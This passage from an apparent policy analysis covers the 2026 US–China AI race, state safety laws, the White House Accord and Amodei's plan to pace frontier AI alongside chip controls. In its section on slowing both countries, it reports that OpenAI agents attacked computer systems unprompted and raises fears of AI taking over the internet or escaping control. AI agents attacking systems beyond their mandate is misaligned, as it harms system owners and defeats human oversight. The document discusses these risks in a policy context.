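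Chinese open models divided people who agreed on the need to beat China. Some critics wanted to label such models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired a council of presidential advisers, said this would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he pointed out that the American companies Cursor and Thinking Machines had built on an earlier Kimi model. In January 2025 Sacks himself had accused DeepSeek of copying OpenAI's models, but he now objected to penalising American developers for unproven allegations.

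He also accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies opposed a blanket ban, the most sweeping restriction under discussion. This counts against the accusation, though a company can oppose a total ban and still want narrower limits on its competitors.

Calls for lighter rules continued. The day after K3's release, Decker (2026) argued in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* that Anthropic's lobbying for regulation and export controls had brought heavy-handed government restrictions. In August, Mark Zuckerberg asked for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But such calls no longer dominated the discussion as they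 had after R1.

### The White House Accord and the state laws

In mid-September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Trump, the Chinese authorities and Nvidia's Jensen Huang all dismissed the executives' fears, according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) agreed with him.

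On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The government is due to set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January 2027. These measures subject AI development to checks without limiting its speed, which may be why Trump accepted them while rejecting a slowdown.

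Three states had gone further and made some safety duties compulsory. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, both from 2026.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
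| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | start of 2027 | similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the strictest of the three, in July 2026, the month in which the American lead looked smallest.

Supporters of such laws had already answered the objection about China in the 2025 debate. They argued that the laws would cost large developers very little, and that some duties, such as requiring developers to explain how they guard unreleased models against theft, would help protect the American lead.

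The Accord gave them a third answer, at least for the six companies. The most burdensome duty in the state laws is Illinois's annual audit, which starts in 2028, and the companies promised Trump they would have outside auditors a year earlier. An audit required by state law may be stricter than a voluntary one, but it is hard to argue that only the stricter audit would make the United States lose the race to China.

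### The argument for slowing both countries

Amodei made the most ambitious use of competition with China in support of safety. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that the AI industry slow down, for two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet.

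He did not propose to stop training new models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan also included strict controls on chips for China, and the argument that connects the two parts runs as follows:

1. AI that helps to build its successors may improve faster than people can learn to control it.
2. An extra year or two before it reaches critical levels of ability would allow developers to reduce the danger greatly.
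3. A company that slows down alone may lose to its competitors, so American companies need the government's help to slow down together.
4. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China may take the lead, which Amodei considers a grave danger.
5. An agreement with China would solve this problem but would be hard to verify. Until there is one, the United States should slow China down by denying it chips.

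Rhodium Group does not endorse these premises, but it also concludes from them that anyone who accepts that America should pace itself has a reason to want the strictest possible controls.

Amodei agrees with the opponents of safety rules in 2025 that the American lead is valuable and that a delay could lose it. They assumed that Chinese developers would not face a comparable delay, whereas he wants the government to impose one. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the September essay he asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad. The November rule on remote access met part of the last request.

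Anthropic had wanted such controls long before it wanted a slowdown. Testifying for the company in the Senate in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the lead in computing power partly to export controls, and says that democracies must lead to shape the rules for AI. The company's case for pacing depends heavily on controls, which it also supports for reasons independent of pacing.

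### How much would China have to slow down?

A simple calculation shows what the argument requires. Measure each country's speed as a fraction of its speed before any slowdown, and assume the two were equal. Then:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

If American labs lead by six months and then work at half speed, Chinese labs that carry on as before will catch up in 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months. American labs will make six months' worth of progress in that time, so the slowdown will give them only six extra months for safety work. To gain a full year, they would have to work at half speed for two years, and their lead would last that long only if controls slowed Chinese labs by at least a quarter.

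If the lead were only three weeks, as it seemed to some after K3, controls would have to slow Chinese labs by about 47 per cent, almost as much as American labs slowed themselves. A strong Chinese model therefore makes pacing harder for American labs to do without losing their lead, and gives people who want pacing a stronger reason to demand controls.

The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat if American labs did, because they learn from American research and train on the output of American models. But nobody has shown that controls can slow Chinese labs by a quarter. By informal estimates, the American lead was about the same in autumn 2026 as in January 2025, though China might have caught up without the controls.

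In November, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable. In early December he said he could support a pause if it were part of a verifiable freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last. He preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

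### Who would benefit?

Sacks replied to the September essay that nobody was stopping Anthropic and OpenAI from slowing down, and that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He thought the companies wanted two things in return, and he objected to both. An exemption from antitrust law would let them "form a cartel", he said, and a government approval process would replace their ordinary liability for harmful products.

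He had a point about approval processes, which can protect established companies from new ones. But his advice doesn't solve the problem in the third step of Amodei's argument. Each company fears that the other will continue, and antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. The advice is also hard to reconcile with his position in January 2025, when he put the American lead at three to six months and complained that Biden's rules had held companies back. A voluntary slowdown would shrink that lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length.

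Other critics also doubted Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants more regulation. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, so it would gain from controls that weakened them.

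Anthropic would benefit from both halves of its proposal, since pacing could preserve its position at home and controls could hold back its foreign rivals. But according to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably too, although a slowdown would make it harder for them to overtake Anthropic. They may share Amodei's fears, or may hope that all the large companies would gain at the expense of small ones. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it does not show which step is wrong.

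Nvidia had the opposite interest. *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by helping China keep up, Nvidia forced American labs to work "faster and harder" and made sensible AI policy more difficult. That may be partly true, but American labs were also competing with one another for customers and investors, and export controls on China would not end that.

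In November Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board. Rhodium Group reports that Sacks called his departure a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Huang was back by 24 November, and Olson (2026), in *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, attributes his return to his loyalty to Trump. Any plan to slow American labs that assumes export controls will hold therefore relies on policies that can change with the president's friendships.

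### Can America contain China and cooperate with it?

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead in the meantime.

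Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in June that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". The two governments had agreed to formal talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing that spring, and in September the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Talks made progress while chip controls were in force, but the controls were fairly loose. The United States had begun to license H200s for China in January and did not restrict rented chips until November, so the talks provide little evidence of how Beijing will respond to the strict policy that Amodei wants.

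In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy, allies and engineers would count for so little. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make all of those unimportant, the United States might not be able to control it either.

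### Was China racing towards the same goal?

The fourth step of the argument also depends on what Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed down. In April 2026 Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told the House committee on China that Beijing's goal was to use AI to improve manufacturing, medicine, research and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Chinese developers and officials were therefore running "several different AI races": to make models efficient, to get people to adopt them and to put AI into robots and vehicles.

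Chan supports this with spending figures. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He also describes the popularity of free Chinese models abroad and the large state investment in robotics. He compares only one Chinese programme, the effort to make chips without foreign technology, to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

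This is good evidence about the government's priorities, but weaker evidence about what Chinese labs would do with more computing power. Chan says they concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack chips and money. A company in that position has to economise whatever its ultimate aim. He also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about general intelligence. And if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs could overtake them by continuing to improve their products, even without a national plan to win a race.

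Chan does not want to abolish the controls. He thinks they slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer term. This view is compatible with Amodei's plan, which relies on the controls to gain a year or two. The drawback would come later, when China had more chips of its own and American labs could no longer count on their lead.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by philosophers and political scientists, argues against trying to win the race at all. It describes three dangers in racing to build AI far more intelligent than people: America might lose, either country might start a war if it feared that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage, or both might neglect safety and lose control of the AI. The paper argues that China is probably not racing yet, citing the absence of both the secrecy of the nuclear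 arms race and public behaviour aimed at reaching superintelligence first. It adds that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it approved the sale of H200s.

The paper also discusses a 2024 proposal by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to build a lead over China and then use part of that lead to make AI safe. The paper objects that China might attack before America could use its advantage, and that American leaders might abuse such power. It also predicts that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. DeepSeek's efficient training runs were a small step in that direction. Once superintelligence could be built that way, a shortage of chips would no longer slow anyone down much. The paper recommends joint research on safety, which could be useful even if the two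 countries never agree on limits.

Its other objection is that a government with a lead may decline to use it for safety. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by specifying how to use the time, with evaluators inside companies and legal limits on the pace of AI development. But by early December 2026 the US government had made only half of the plan binding. Exporters needed a licence before a foreign data centre could rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, but no federal law limited how fast American companies could develop AI.
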